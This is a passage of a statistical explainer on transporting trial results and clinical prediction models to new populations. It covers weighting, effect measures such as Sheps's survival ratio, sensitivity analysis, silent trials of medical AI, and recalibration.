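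*Weighting* adjusts the trial to look like the target. The analyst combines the trial patients with the sample from the target population and estimates, from each person's characteristics, the odds that they come from the target rather than the trial. Each trial patient then counts in proportion to those odds. With 1,000 people from each population, the example works out like this:

| Disease | Trial patients | Hospital patients | Weight | Trial patients after weighting |
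|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 800 | 400 | 400 / 800 = 0.5 | 400 |
| Severe | 200 | 600 | 600 / 200 = 3 | 600 |

The weighted trial has the hospital's mix of patients, and comparing its treated and untreated groups gives an estimated effect of 6.8 points. But the 200 severe patients now carry 60% of the weight, which makes the estimate less precise. A standard way to measure this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500, so the estimate is about as precise as one from an unweighted trial with half as many patients.

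A third method starts with the outcome model's predictions for the target and adds the weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts a risk of 10.4% for every treated patient. The actual risk in the trial is 2.4 points lower for mild patients and 9.6 points higher for severe ones. Weighted by the hospital's mix of 40% mild and 60% severe patients, the average error is 0.4 × (−2.4) + 0.6 × 9.6 = 4.8 points. Adding this to 10.4% gives 15.2%, the correct risk.

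If the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average out to about zero and the prediction is still valid. Statisticians call this method *doubly robust* because only one of the two models has to be right. It doesn't protect against error when both models leave out an important characteristic.

### What happened when researchers transported heart trials

*Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found 15 published papers that applied trial results to patients in ordinary care. Two of the trials tested heart failure drugs, and researchers transported their results to a Scottish registry of 8,012 patients, who were older than the trial patients and had worse kidney function. The first trial, COMET, compared carvedilol with metoprolol in 3,029 patients from 15 European countries. The second compared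 digoxin with a placebo in 6,800 patients. Another paper used an American trial that compared 30 months of anti-clotting drugs after a stent with 12 months, and transported its results to 568,540 patients in a US registry.

| Trial and result | In the trial (95% interval) | In the target (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carvedilol: odds ratio for death | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.93) | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
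| Digoxin: odds ratio for death | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.21) |
| Longer anti-clotting treatment: major heart events and strokes, in points | −1.90 (−2.95 to −0.92) | −0.52 (−2.62 to 1.03) |
| Longer anti-clotting treatment: moderate or severe bleeding, in points | +0.89 (0.33 to 1.51) | +1.15 (−0.08 to 2.45) |

Carvedilol appears to work better in Scotland than in the trial, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judging by its interval, the Scottish estimate is about as precise as one from a trial of fewer than 200 patients. It also depends on the assumptions, because nobody has checked it by randomising patients in the registry.

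The stent results could change a treatment decision. Longer treatment prevented about two major events for every extra bleed in the trial, but caused about two extra bleeds for every event it prevented in the registry. The registry estimates are too uncertain to show that longer treatment does more harm than good there, but they are a good reason not to apply the trial's average to everyone with a stent.

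### How the conditions fail

All these estimates depend on *exchangeability*, the assumption that people in the two populations who are alike on the measured characteristics would do equally well on the same treatment, or at least benefit equally. The predictions from the lung screening trial stayed too low even after adjustment, which suggests that something unmeasured differed.

This may be a common problem. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) cites recent work by Jin and colleagues, who found that hidden differences between people whose measured characteristics match often matter more than the differences researchers measure. If so, reweighting will often correct the smaller part of the error.

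If nobody in a trial lived in Malawi, an analyst who wants to estimate the treatment's effect there has to work out which features of Malawi change the effect, perhaps malaria or delays in getting treatment, and find trial patients who varied in those respects. Adding "country" to the model doesn't work, because the trial can't show how living in Malawi changes the effect. Degtiar and Rose explain that the adjustment can't include a variable that completely separates the two populations, such as location.

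When several trials have tested the same treatment, researchers can partly check exchangeability by comparing the effects in similar patients across trials, as Dahabreh and colleagues do. If patients with severe disease gain 10 points in one trial and 3 in another, and chance can't explain the gap, the assumption fails for at least one of the trials. Agreement between trials is reassuring, but the target population could still differ from all the trial populations.

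The second condition, *positivity*, is that every kind of patient in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues use the example of 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, in people with kidney disease but not diabetes. Seven of the trials enrolled no African Americans, who made up only 6% of participants overall. Kidney disease in African Americans usually has a different cause than in the other patients, and the amount of protein they lose in their urine also differs. The drugs worked much better in patients who lost a lot of protein.

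Weighting makes such a gap obvious. If the trial had enrolled only mild patients, the weight for severe patients would be 600 / 0, which is undefined. If it had enrolled a few severe patients, each would have a very large weight and the effective sample size would fall sharply. Outcome modelling is more dangerous because the model will still produce a plausible number by extending the pattern it found in mild patients.

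Pooling trials can fill some gaps. If one trial enrolled patients with mild high blood pressure and another enrolled patients with severe high blood pressure, together they can cover a clinic that treats both, provided each trial's results hold for the matching patients at the clinic. If gaps remain, Yang and colleagues suggest restricting the estimate to the kinds of patients the trials covered. Decision support software would then have to withhold its prediction for everyone else, which seems better than giving them a prediction unsupported by evidence.

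### Using only summary statistics from the target

Hospitals and governments often can't share individual patient records, but they may be willing to publish averages. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) uses individual records from the source population and only averages from the target population.

They start with an existing method called *entropy balancing*, which weights the source patients so that their averages match the published ones, while keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. If z is 1 for severe disease and 0 for mild, each patient's weight is proportional to exp(λz), and the computer chooses the λ that produces the match. In the example, λ is about 1.79, which gives severe patients six times the weight of mild ones. The earlier weights of 3 and 0.5 have the same ratio, but this time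 the hospital had to supply only one number, its 40% share of mild patients.

Averages can leave out important combinations of patient characteristics, though. Two hospitals might both report that half their patients are over 60 and half have large tumours, but the large tumours could be in the older patients at one hospital and the younger patients at the other. Entropy balancing on these averages would give both hospitals the same estimated treatment effect.

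The new method lets the analyst include combinations of this kind in a model of the weights. It also allows for random error in the published averages. If the target supplies more averages than the model has unknowns, the analyst can use the extra ones to test whether the model fits.

Sheng and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data where such a combination mattered. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. With a continuous outcome, the intervals from entropy balancing did so only 66% to 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for the new method. But the researchers had given the new method the correct form of model, and when they gave it a wrong one, its bias was similar to that of entropy balancing.

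They then tried both methods on US breast cancer records, using 3,140 patients with household incomes above $75,000 to predict deaths among 1,395 patients with incomes below $40,000. Entropy balancing closed only part of the gap between the two groups. The researchers tried adding three combinations of variables to the new method, and the test rejected two. With the third, tumour size and age, the predictions were close to the death rates in the poorer group over two years.

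This is a fair check because the method hadn't used the poorer patients' deaths to make its predictions. But it is far from a test of worldwide use, because both groups came from the same country's cancer registries and the researchers transported death rates rather than a treatment effect.

### How wrong could the assumption be?

No method can rule out unmeasured differences, but an analyst can work out how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022) do this in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* with a number they call η. For a yes-or-no outcome, they assume that the odds of the outcome in the target population are e^η times the odds among similar trial participants who got the same treatment, so exchangeability holds if η is 0.

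They use a separate η for treated and untreated patients, and in their analysis make one the negative of the other. In the mild and severe example, this raises the odds of death with treatment and lowers the odds without it. The 6.8-point benefit disappears when η for treated patients reaches about 0.24. At that point, treated patients at the hospital have 27% higher odds of death than treated trial patients with disease of the same severity, and untreated patients have 21% lower odds than their trial counterparts. An analyst can then ask local doctors whether hidden differences that large are believable.

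The researchers applied the method to a trial comparing heart surgery plus drugs with drugs alone. They had complete records for 733 randomised patients and 955 others who were eligible but not randomised. They varied η from 0 to 1. Setting η to 1 multiplies one treatment's odds of death by 2.7 and divides the other's by 2.7. The estimates for the 955 non-randomised patients depended more on η than the estimates for everyone eligible, because the estimates for the 955 relied entirely on extrapolation. Estimates for patients in a country where no trial took place also rely entirely on extrapolation.

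Someone still has to decide which values of η are plausible. Dahabreh and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult, and that the best way to elicit the information from medical experts is uncertain.

### How much judgement this saves

The hypothetical product that needed 500,000 tailored conclusions might need only 5,000 diagrams, one for each pair of treatment and outcome, because the causes of an outcome are often much the same everywhere. A computer can do the calculations for each population.

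The squares are harder to reuse because they show how one population differs from the source. In the worst case, an analyst would have to reconsider them for all 500,000 combinations. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that placing the squares takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal graph. But each decision is written down, so a local doctor can dispute it, and correcting it once corrects the estimates for every patient in that population.

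Yang and colleagues call transport "promising but partial". They find it more credible when researchers have measured the main effect modifiers and the two populations overlap. They think transported estimates should usually support other evidence rather than serve as the main proof that a treatment works.

Measuring the target population can take little work. In the example, a clinic that recorded the severity of about 370 patients would know its share of mild cases to within 5 percentage points, and therefore the average benefit to within 0.4 points, assuming the trial's figures of 2 and 10 points are correct. Checking the predicted thrombosis risk took about as many patients but required following them all up, whereas here the clinic only has to assess each patient once.

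Even so, the places with the least data will get the worst estimates. Scotland already had a heart failure registry, while many rural clinics would first have to collect basic records. The method can be used outside rich countries, and Yang and colleagues mention researchers who transported the survival effects of an HIV trial to Thailand and Ethiopia as well as the United States. But trials are also less likely to have enrolled patients like those at a remote clinic. Counting the clinic's patients would show which kinds of patients the trial lacked, but measuring the treatment's effect on them would take a new trial.

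## Choosing an effect measure from how the treatment works

Many clinics can't measure every way their patients differ from a trial's participants, but they may know how often their patients suffer a particular outcome without treatment. If the treatment works in a simple enough way, that baseline risk may be the only local data an analyst needs, but the analyst has to choose the effect measure that matches how the treatment works.

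Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, proposed a rule for this choice in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1958. For treatments that lower the risk of an outcome, she recommended the risk ratio, which compares the proportions of people who have the outcome with and without treatment. For treatments that raise the risk, she recommended the survival ratio, which compares the proportions who avoid the outcome. Her paper was titled "Shall we count the living or the dead?", and Huitfeldt and colleagues reused the title when they revived her rule in 2021.

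### Counting the people a treatment could affect

According to Huitfeldt, Sheps's examples were the polio vaccine and smoking. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100 of 10,000 unvaccinated children would get polio, and that the vaccine would prevent 80 of those cases. The risk ratio is 20 / 100 = 0.2, so the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. The number of children who escape polio rises by 0.8%, from 9,900 to 9,980, but that figure mostly reflects how many children were never going to get polio.

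Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people would survive the next 20 years if they didn't smoke, and that smoking kills 90 of those 900. The survival ratio is 810 / 900 = 0.9, so smoking kills 10% of the people who would otherwise live. Deaths rise by 90%, from 100 to 190, but that percentage compares the extra deaths with 100 people who would have died anyway, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous smoking is.

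In both cases, Sheps measured the effect as a share of the people it could happen to. For a harmful effect, let θ (theta) be the share of people who suffer the outcome because of the treatment, among those who would otherwise have escaped it. If p₀ is the risk without treatment and p₁ is the risk with it, then

p₁ = p₀ + (1 − p₀)θ

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − p₁ = (1 − p₀)(1 − θ), so the survival ratio is 1 − θ, which does not depend on the baseline risk.

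In the thrombosis trial, the drug raised the risk of a clot from 1% to 2%, so θ = (0.02 − 0.01) / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101. For the patient whose baseline risk is 5%, the predicted risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0101 ≈ 6%, whereas assuming a constant risk ratio gave 10%.

Similarly, if a treatment prevents the outcome in a share φ of the people who would otherwise suffer it, then p₁ = p₀(1 − φ), so the risk ratio is 1 − φ at every baseline risk.

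For the thrombosis patient, the 6% rests on three assumptions:

- The drug never prevents a clot in anyone. Statisticians call this *monotonicity*.
- People who would get a clot anyway are no more and no less likely than others to be susceptible to the drug.
- The share of susceptible people is the same in the trial and in the patient's population, or the analyst has adjusted for whatever makes it differ.

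In *Count the living or the dead?*, Modrák suspects that the second assumption can hold only approximately, and only for rare outcomes, because the drug can cause fewer clots in a population where many clots have other causes. This seems mistaken, because one person can have both an unhealthy lifestyle and a mutation that makes the drug dangerous, so the two can be independent at any baseline risk.

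### Revolvers, insecticides and penicillin

Russian roulette satisfies all three assumptions, so the survival ratio gave the right answer for it earlier. The ratio is 5/6 in every country, however healthy the players are, unless something changes the gun's effect. *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* suggests checking how many chambers each country's revolvers have, and whether players in one country miss more often because they are drunk.

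The risk difference is nearly as good when few people would die anyway, but Colnet and colleagues show that it shrinks toward zero as the baseline risk rises. If 60% of people would die without playing Russian roulette, playing adds only 6.7 percentage points to the risk of death.

Insecticides work in much the same way. Entomologists still use a formula for the effect of insect sprays that W. S. Abbott of the US Department of Agriculture published in 1925. It is equivalent to Sheps's rule for harm. If 10% of unsprayed insects die and 55% of sprayed ones do, the spray has killed 45 of every 90 that would otherwise have survived, or 50%.

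Which effect measure stays constant across populations can depend on the biology of the treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues imagine that 1% of people in every population carry a gene that makes penicillin cause anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. If 0.5% of a population would have this reaction without penicillin, the drug raises the risk to about 1.5%, a risk ratio of 3. If the baseline risk is 5%, the drug raises it to about 6%, a risk ratio of 1.2. The survival ratio is 0.99 in both populations.

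Huitfeldt and colleagues call the gene a *switch*, because it determines whether the treatment has any effect on a person. A different kind of switch would make the risk ratio constant instead. For the thrombosis drug, a constant risk ratio of 2 would be correct if half of all people were naturally protected against clots from any cause and the drug removed that protection. In the penicillin example, this would require a gene that prevents every kind of allergic reaction as long as the carrier avoids penicillin, which they reasonably call unrealistic.

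They also suggest an evolutionary reason why such switches should be rare. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so a gene for penicillin allergy did them no harm and could survive. A gene that prevented all allergies in people who didn't take penicillin would have been so useful that everyone would now have it. The argument doesn't apply to characteristics such as sex, which had no default state in our past, and they don't claim their rule works in such cases.

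Sheps's rule can fail for drugs that cause harm by removing a protection nearly everyone has. Suppose a drug that suppresses the immune system raises the risk of tuberculosis from 0.1% to 0.3% in a country where the disease is rare. In a country where the risk without the drug is 2%, the survival ratio, which the rule would use, predicts a risk of 2.2% with the drug, while the risk ratio predicts 6%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because many more people in the second country are exposed to the bacterium and the drug weakens their defence against it. Software that applied Sheps's rule automatically would badly underestimate the danger in countries where tuberculosis is common.

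Huitfeldt and colleagues themselves point out that the benefit half of the rule shouldn't be used for deaths from all causes, because no treatment prevents every kind of death. If a heart drug prevents 40% of heart deaths, the risk ratio for death from any cause is 0.8 where heart disease causes half of all deaths, but 0.9 where it causes a quarter.

Huitfeldt notes that researchers in toxicology, psychology, philosophy and computer science independently arrived at versions of the same idea, and takes this as a sign of its appeal. This agreement suggests that people find it natural to think about causes this way, but it is weak evidence that any particular drug works this way. The rule therefore seems best treated as a default that someone who knows the drug can overrule.

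### The rule as software would apply it

Software needs a single instruction that covers both benefits and harms. Van der Laan, Hubbard and Jewell supplied one in 2007 with the *switch relative risk*, which applies Sheps's rule automatically. In 2018, Baker and Jackson independently put the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Their number is the θ used above for harms, and it is negative for benefits:

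| Effect in the trial | θ | Predicted risk at baseline b |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment raises risk | (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) | b + (1 − b)θ |
| No effect | 0 | b |
| Treatment lowers risk | (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ | b(1 + θ) |

If a treatment lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, θ is −0.5, and a patient with a baseline risk of 3% has a predicted risk of 1.5%. If it raises the risk from 2% to 4%, θ is about 0.02, and the same patient's predicted risk is about 5%.

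This rule can't produce an impossible figure such as the 120% that a constant risk ratio gave earlier. It also leads researchers to the same ratio whether they record deaths or survivors, because anything that raises the risk of dying lowers the chance of surviving.

Andrew Gelman, who published Modrák's post on his blog, objected that researchers don't always know whether a treatment raises or lowers a risk, even after seeing the data. Suppose the risk of a side effect is 1% without a drug, and a trial shows only that the risk with it is between 0.5% and 2%. For a patient with a baseline risk of 5%, a constant risk ratio gives a range of 2.5% to 10%, while the switch relative risk gives 2.5% to 6%. The rule can still be applied, but it makes the drug look safer for this patient than the constant risk ratio does, when nobody knows whether the drug causes harm. An analyst should be sure that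 the survival ratio suits the drug before letting software show the narrower range.

A developer who finds the switch relative risk too awkward can approximate it with two familiar measures, the risk ratio for benefits and the risk difference for harms. Some leading practitioners of evidence-based medicine have recommended this combination since around 1990. The approximation works well when the outcome is rare, and it also gives 6% for the thrombosis patient.

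### The exchange with Cinelli and Pearl

The selection diagrams described in the previous section seem at first not to solve the roulette problem. *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* calls Pearl and Bareinboim's method mathematically valid but says it "throws the baby out with the bathwater". The method carries over risks instead of an effect measure, so the analyst has to measure every cause of the outcome that differs between the two populations.

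Huitfeldt gives the example of a trial of homeopathy that finds no effect on heart disease in men. Most people would guess that it has no effect in women either. To reach that conclusion with a selection diagram, he argues, researchers would have to know and measure all the causes of heart disease that differ between men and women.

Cinelli and Pearl (2020) replied in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* using his own example of Russian roulette. In their version, a trial in Los Angeles finds that 1% of non-players and 17.5% of players die. The mayor of New York, where the baseline risk is 5%, wants to know how many people would die if he made everyone play.

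They begin with the simplest diagram, in which an arrow runs from playing to death and a square points to death because the cities' death rates differ. They agree with Huitfeldt that this diagram doesn't allow any prediction for New York. Then they add the common knowledge that either poor health or bad luck with the revolver is enough to kill a player. Only health differs between the cities, so only health gets a square, and no arrow connects health with luck.

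New York's death rate now follows in three steps:

1. In Los Angeles, the game killed (17.5 − 1) / 99 = 1/6 of the people who would otherwise have lived.
2. No square points to luck, so the game would kill the same share in New York.
3. In New York, 5% would die anyway, and the game would kill 1/6 of the other 95%, for a total of 20.8%.

This is the survival ratio calculation under another name, and nobody had to measure anyone's health.

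Cinelli and Pearl accepted that an ordinary selection diagram can't produce this result, because the answer depends on how the causes combine, which arrows alone don't show. In an online discussion of the preprint he wrote with colleagues, Huitfeldt accepted that Cinelli and Pearl had shown how to produce the result with causal graphs, though he still doubted that graphs are the easiest way to capture the idea. The preprint's 2022 revision includes an appendix that makes the argument with graphs. In an online post of the same title, Cinelli and Pearl maintain that selection diagrams are indispensable, partly because they protect analysts from unjustified generalisations.

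The remaining disagreement is mostly about notation, since both methods need the same facts and give the same number. The diagram has one practical advantage for a product used in many countries, which is that it shows local reviewers which assumptions they could dispute. If New York's revolvers had five chambers, a reviewer could add a square pointing to luck to mark the difference, and the prediction would no longer follow.

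Cinelli and Pearl also dropped monotonicity, allowing a treatment to save some people and harm others, but still assumed that the shares saved and harmed are the same in both populations. In the thrombosis example, their formula gives the patient a risk between 1.9% and 6.0%. At the low end, the drug would prevent every clot that would have happened without it and cause clots in about 2% of the other people. This fits the trial perfectly but is hard to believe. If the drug does prevent some clots, 6% is too high for this patient, and the 10% from the risk ratio is even further off.

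A second trial can replace the assumption of monotonicity. Suppose Chicago runs the roulette trial too, and 10% of non-players and 25% of players die. The two trials give two equations with two unknowns, the share saved and the share killed, and the only solution is that the game saves nobody and kills 1/6. If 5% of Chicago's non-players had died instead, the share saved would have come out negative, which is impossible, so the analyst would know that the game's effect differs between the two cities. Software could run this check automatically whenever a new trial appears, although real trials are noisy enough to produce a slightly negative share by chance.

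### When high-risk patients are also more susceptible

In Cinelli and Pearl's diagram, no arrow connects a player's health with the position of the bullet, but medicine often has a connection of this kind. A commenter in the same online discussion argued that traits that make a person prone to a side effect even without the drug may also make the drug more likely to trigger it. If a doctor knows that a patient has a high baseline risk, the patient probably has more of those traits than the trial's participants did, so the survival ratio will underestimate the danger.

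Allergies are the obvious example, and Huitfeldt had used one himself. *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* describes a drug that raises the risk of an allergic reaction from 1% to 2%, and a doctor who is considering it for a patient with a severe peanut allergy and a baseline risk of 10%. The risk ratio predicts that the drug would raise this patient's risk to 20%, and the survival ratio predicts 10.9%. Huitfeldt thought it would be "insanity" to predict 20% and preferred the survival ratio. But a person with one allergy may well be more likely to have another, and Huitfeldt agreed with the commenter that this breaks the assumptions of his model.

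How much difference could it make? For the thrombosis patient, we can vary θ and recalculate the risk:

| Patient's susceptibility compared with the trial's | Predicted risk | Extra clots per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.3% | 0.3 |
| The same | 6.0% | 1.0 |
| Twice | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Three times | 7.9% | 2.9 |
| 5.2 times | 10.0% | 5.0 |

The last row shows the risk under a constant risk ratio. This patient's baseline risk is 5 times the trial's, so using a constant risk ratio means assuming that susceptibility rises in proportion to baseline risk, or slightly faster, while using a constant survival ratio means assuming that it doesn't rise at all. Both assumptions are extreme, and for many side effects the truth probably lies between them. For the patient with the peanut allergy, a risk of 20% would require 11 times the trial's susceptibility, and even three times would give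 only 12.7%.

A range can be enough to make a decision. In the first section, the drug prevented another event, about as bad as a clot, in 3 of every 100 patients like this one. If susceptibility is between a third of the trial's and three times the trial's, the drug causes fewer than 3 extra clots per 100 patients, so the doctor should prescribe it. The upper end of that range is close to the limit, because at about 3.1 times the trial's susceptibility, the extra clots would equal the events prevented. Software could show a reviewing clinician the range of 5.3% to 7.9% and whether the decision changes within it, which would be more useful than showing 6% alone.

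Huitfeldt replies to the commenter that the severity of the problem depends on how strongly baseline risk and susceptibility are correlated. A small correlation has a negligible effect on the prediction. With a moderate one, an analyst can probably still put bounds on the true effect, but a strong one may invalidate the analysis completely. He also thinks that starting from the wrong ratio makes all these problems "orders of magnitude more difficult" to handle.

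The first part of this reply is sound, but the analyst still has to find out which case applies. The trial's overall results of 1% and 2% don't show whether the correlation is weak or strong. Thrombosis may well be one of the harder cases. Modrák suggests that a drug could push people whose blood already clots easily "over the edge", and those people have a high baseline risk. If the trial measured how easily participants' blood clots, the analyst could estimate θ separately for people with high and low readings. For allergic reactions, Huitfeldt and colleagues similarly recommend adjusting for signs of a general tendency to allergy. Without such measurements, somebody has to choose the range for θ from knowledge of the drug. The range of a third to three times is only an illustration here.

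### Testing the rule

The benefit half of the rule did well in a small test. Cinelli and Pearl used three trials of vitamin A supplements for children, two in Indonesia and one in Nepal. The percentages and effect measures below come from the trials' published counts:

| Trial | Deaths without vitamin A | Deaths with vitamin A | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh, Indonesia | 1.06% | 0.78% | 0.73 | −0.29 points |
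| Sarlahi, Nepal | 1.48% | 1.05% | 0.71 | −0.44 points |
| West Java, Indonesia | 4.59% | 3.22% | 0.70 | −1.37 points |

Using only the Aceh trial and West Java's deaths without vitamin A, they predicted that 3.3% of the treated children in West Java would die, and 3.2% did. The 95% interval was fairly wide, from 2.5% to 4.4%, but the match is impressive given that the baseline risk in West Java was more than four times as high as in Aceh. Carrying over the risk difference would have given 4.3%. The odds ratio would have given 3.4%, however, so we can't tell from this test whether it or the risk ratio is the better choice.

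The outcome in these trials was death, so the earlier warning about all-cause mortality applies. Cinelli and Pearl suspect that vitamin A works by preventing or shortening illnesses such as measles and diarrhoea. They advise caution where other causes of death are more common, because the risk ratio would probably be closer to 1.

The three trials provide no evidence about the harm half, which the thrombosis patient's predicted risk depends on. Huitfeldt and colleagues want researchers to test it, but they warn that the standard tests for differences between trials detect variation better on some measures than on others, so a measure may look stable only because the test is weak for that measure.

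*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* gives its own short proof that the survival ratio stays constant in cases like the revolver. But it calls the idea of choosing a measure this way "contentious" and says that no philosophical argument alone can show that it applies more widely than the alternatives. It also predicts that the empirical evidence on this question will remain open to dispute.

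Comparing how well each effect measure predicts new results would avoid the problem with the standard tests. Researchers could take side effects that several trials of the same drug had recorded at different baseline risks. For each trial, they would use each measure to predict the treated group's risk from the other trials, then count how often each measure came closest. At a baseline risk of 5%, distinguishing a doubling to 10% from the 6% predicted by the survival ratio would take roughly 1,300 patients in each group, by the usual standards for a trial. Few single trials have that many high-risk participants, but a meta-analysis might, if the trials reported side effects separately for high-risk and low-risk patients.

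## Testing, recalibrating and monitoring prediction models at each site

Much medical software predicts a single risk, such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or classifies scans as showing disease or not, rather than estimating treatment effects. These predictions are easier to check than treatment effects, because a hospital can count how many patients with a predicted risk of 10% later had the outcome.

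A prediction model that works at one site can fail at another. In 1961, Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease using probabilities from his own site, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) describe the same pattern in modern models in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*. Adding a second hospital's data to the training set improves performance at that hospital, but at a third the model may again do little better than chance.

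### Developers' mistakes and real differences between sites

Lasko and colleagues separate faults that a developer can avoid from differences in how medical data arise. The avoidable faults include *overfitting*, where a model relies on patterns that occurred in the training data by chance, and *information leaks*, where the training data contain clues that won't exist when clinicians use the model. Suppose a developer trains a sepsis model on records that run from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who got it, and from admission to discharge for everyone else. Patients usually come off a ventilator near discharge, so the model will associate coming off one with not having sepsis, which improves its test results but is useless on the ward.

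A developer can also train a model to predict the wrong outcome. A 1997 model predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with the usual hospital care, but its developers wanted to know who could safely go home. Patients with asthma survived unusually often because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. Anyone who used the model to decide whom to send home would have chosen some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

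The best-known recent failure involved a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Hospitals had already adopted it widely when independent researchers tested it in 2021. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers found the model separated patients with and without sepsis poorly, missed many cases and could burden staff with alerts. Lasko and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in performance to the researchers' more careful definition of sepsis.

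Other differences between sites arise without anyone making a mistake, because diseases have different causes in different places and hospitals record them differently. Doctors usually order a test because they suspect a problem, so a model can learn to treat the existence of a result as a sign of that suspicion. This inference fails at a hospital that gives every patient the same test on arrival. A powerful model can even infer something about a patient from which machine took an X-ray or whether a blood test was done at a weekend. Lasko and colleagues reasonably don't call this cheating, since radiologists also want to know who ordered a scan and why.

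They suspect that these inherent differences cause many of the failures, but they know of no experiment that has measured what share. That share matters for software sold worldwide, because a better developer can remove a leak but can't make every hospital order tests for the same reasons.

### The same test where the disease is rarer

Even a test that works equally well everywhere can mislead. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Suppose a test scores 90% on both. A hospital where 20% of patients have the disease and a clinic where 2% have it each test 1,000 people:

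| | Hospital (20% have the disease) | Clinic (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

A doctor who moved from the hospital to the clinic and kept trusting the flags would be wrong about five of every six flagged patients. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws on tuberculosis testing, therefore recommends judging a test's threshold for a positive result against the disease and population in each setting.

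Sensitivity and specificity can change too. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found that at least one varied significantly with prevalence in 35% of the meta-analyses they examined. They think the likely reason is that the range of patients also changes with prevalence. In a larger sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common.

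At the clinic, this pattern would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cases. If sensitivity were 75% and specificity 95% (invented figures), the test would correctly flag 15 people and wrongly flag 49, so 23% of flags would be right. But it would miss five of the 20 people with the disease instead of two. Correcting only for prevalence would not reveal those three extra missed cases.

### Testing the software silently

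A hospital can run a *silent trial* to find many of these problems before the software affects anyone. The software makes predictions for new patients as they arrive, but clinicians don't see the predictions, and researchers later compare them with what happened to the patients.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, its AUC was 0.90 out of a possible 1. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys in 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

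The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and differed in which side was obstructed. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the image file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys.

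An analyst listing the differences between two groups of infants would probably have thought of age, and might have thought of the side of the obstruction, but would be unlikely to have thought of the file format. The main advantage of a silent trial over reasoning about the differences in advance is that it can reveal a problem nobody has imagined.

Somebody at each site has to check the model's predictions against local outcomes. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer described verifying the outputs against the clinical facts on site. The review found no formal guidelines for running these trials. Its corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, calls this gap concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in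 medicine* (2026).

Silent trials also can't show how clinicians will respond to the software. A model can pass one and still cause harm through automation bias once clinicians see its predictions.

### Recalibrating the predictions

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated, for example by giving everyone twice their true risk. If a silent trial shows this, the hospital can often keep the model and adjust its output:

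log odds of new prediction = a + b × log odds of old prediction

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The *intercept*, a, moves all the predictions up or down, and the *slope*, b, spreads them out or pulls them together. If a is 0 and b is 1, the predictions stay the same.

To estimate both numbers, an analyst fits a logistic regression to local patients, with the outcome as the thing to predict and the old log odds as the only input. To estimate the intercept alone, the analyst fixes b at 1. Here are two possible corrections for a model that predicts 10% for patients whose true risk is 6%:

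| Old prediction | New intercept only (a = −0.55, b = 1) | New intercept and slope (a = −1.21, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 19.8% | 14.1% |

The first correction suits a hospital where every patient's odds are lower than the model predicts, and the second suits one where the model also exaggerates the differences between patients. A hospital couldn't tell which correction it needed by looking only at patients with a predicted risk of 10%.

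A model's error at a new site can be large. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* (2026) tested existing models that predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy. One model's intercept had to rise by about 1.8, which multiplies the odds by about six. At that hospital, a patient with a predicted risk of 5% would have had an actual risk of about 24%. Updating the intercept removed nearly all of the average error. Updating the slope as well made the calibration perfect by both measures, but the fitting procedure guarantees this in the patients used for the fit.

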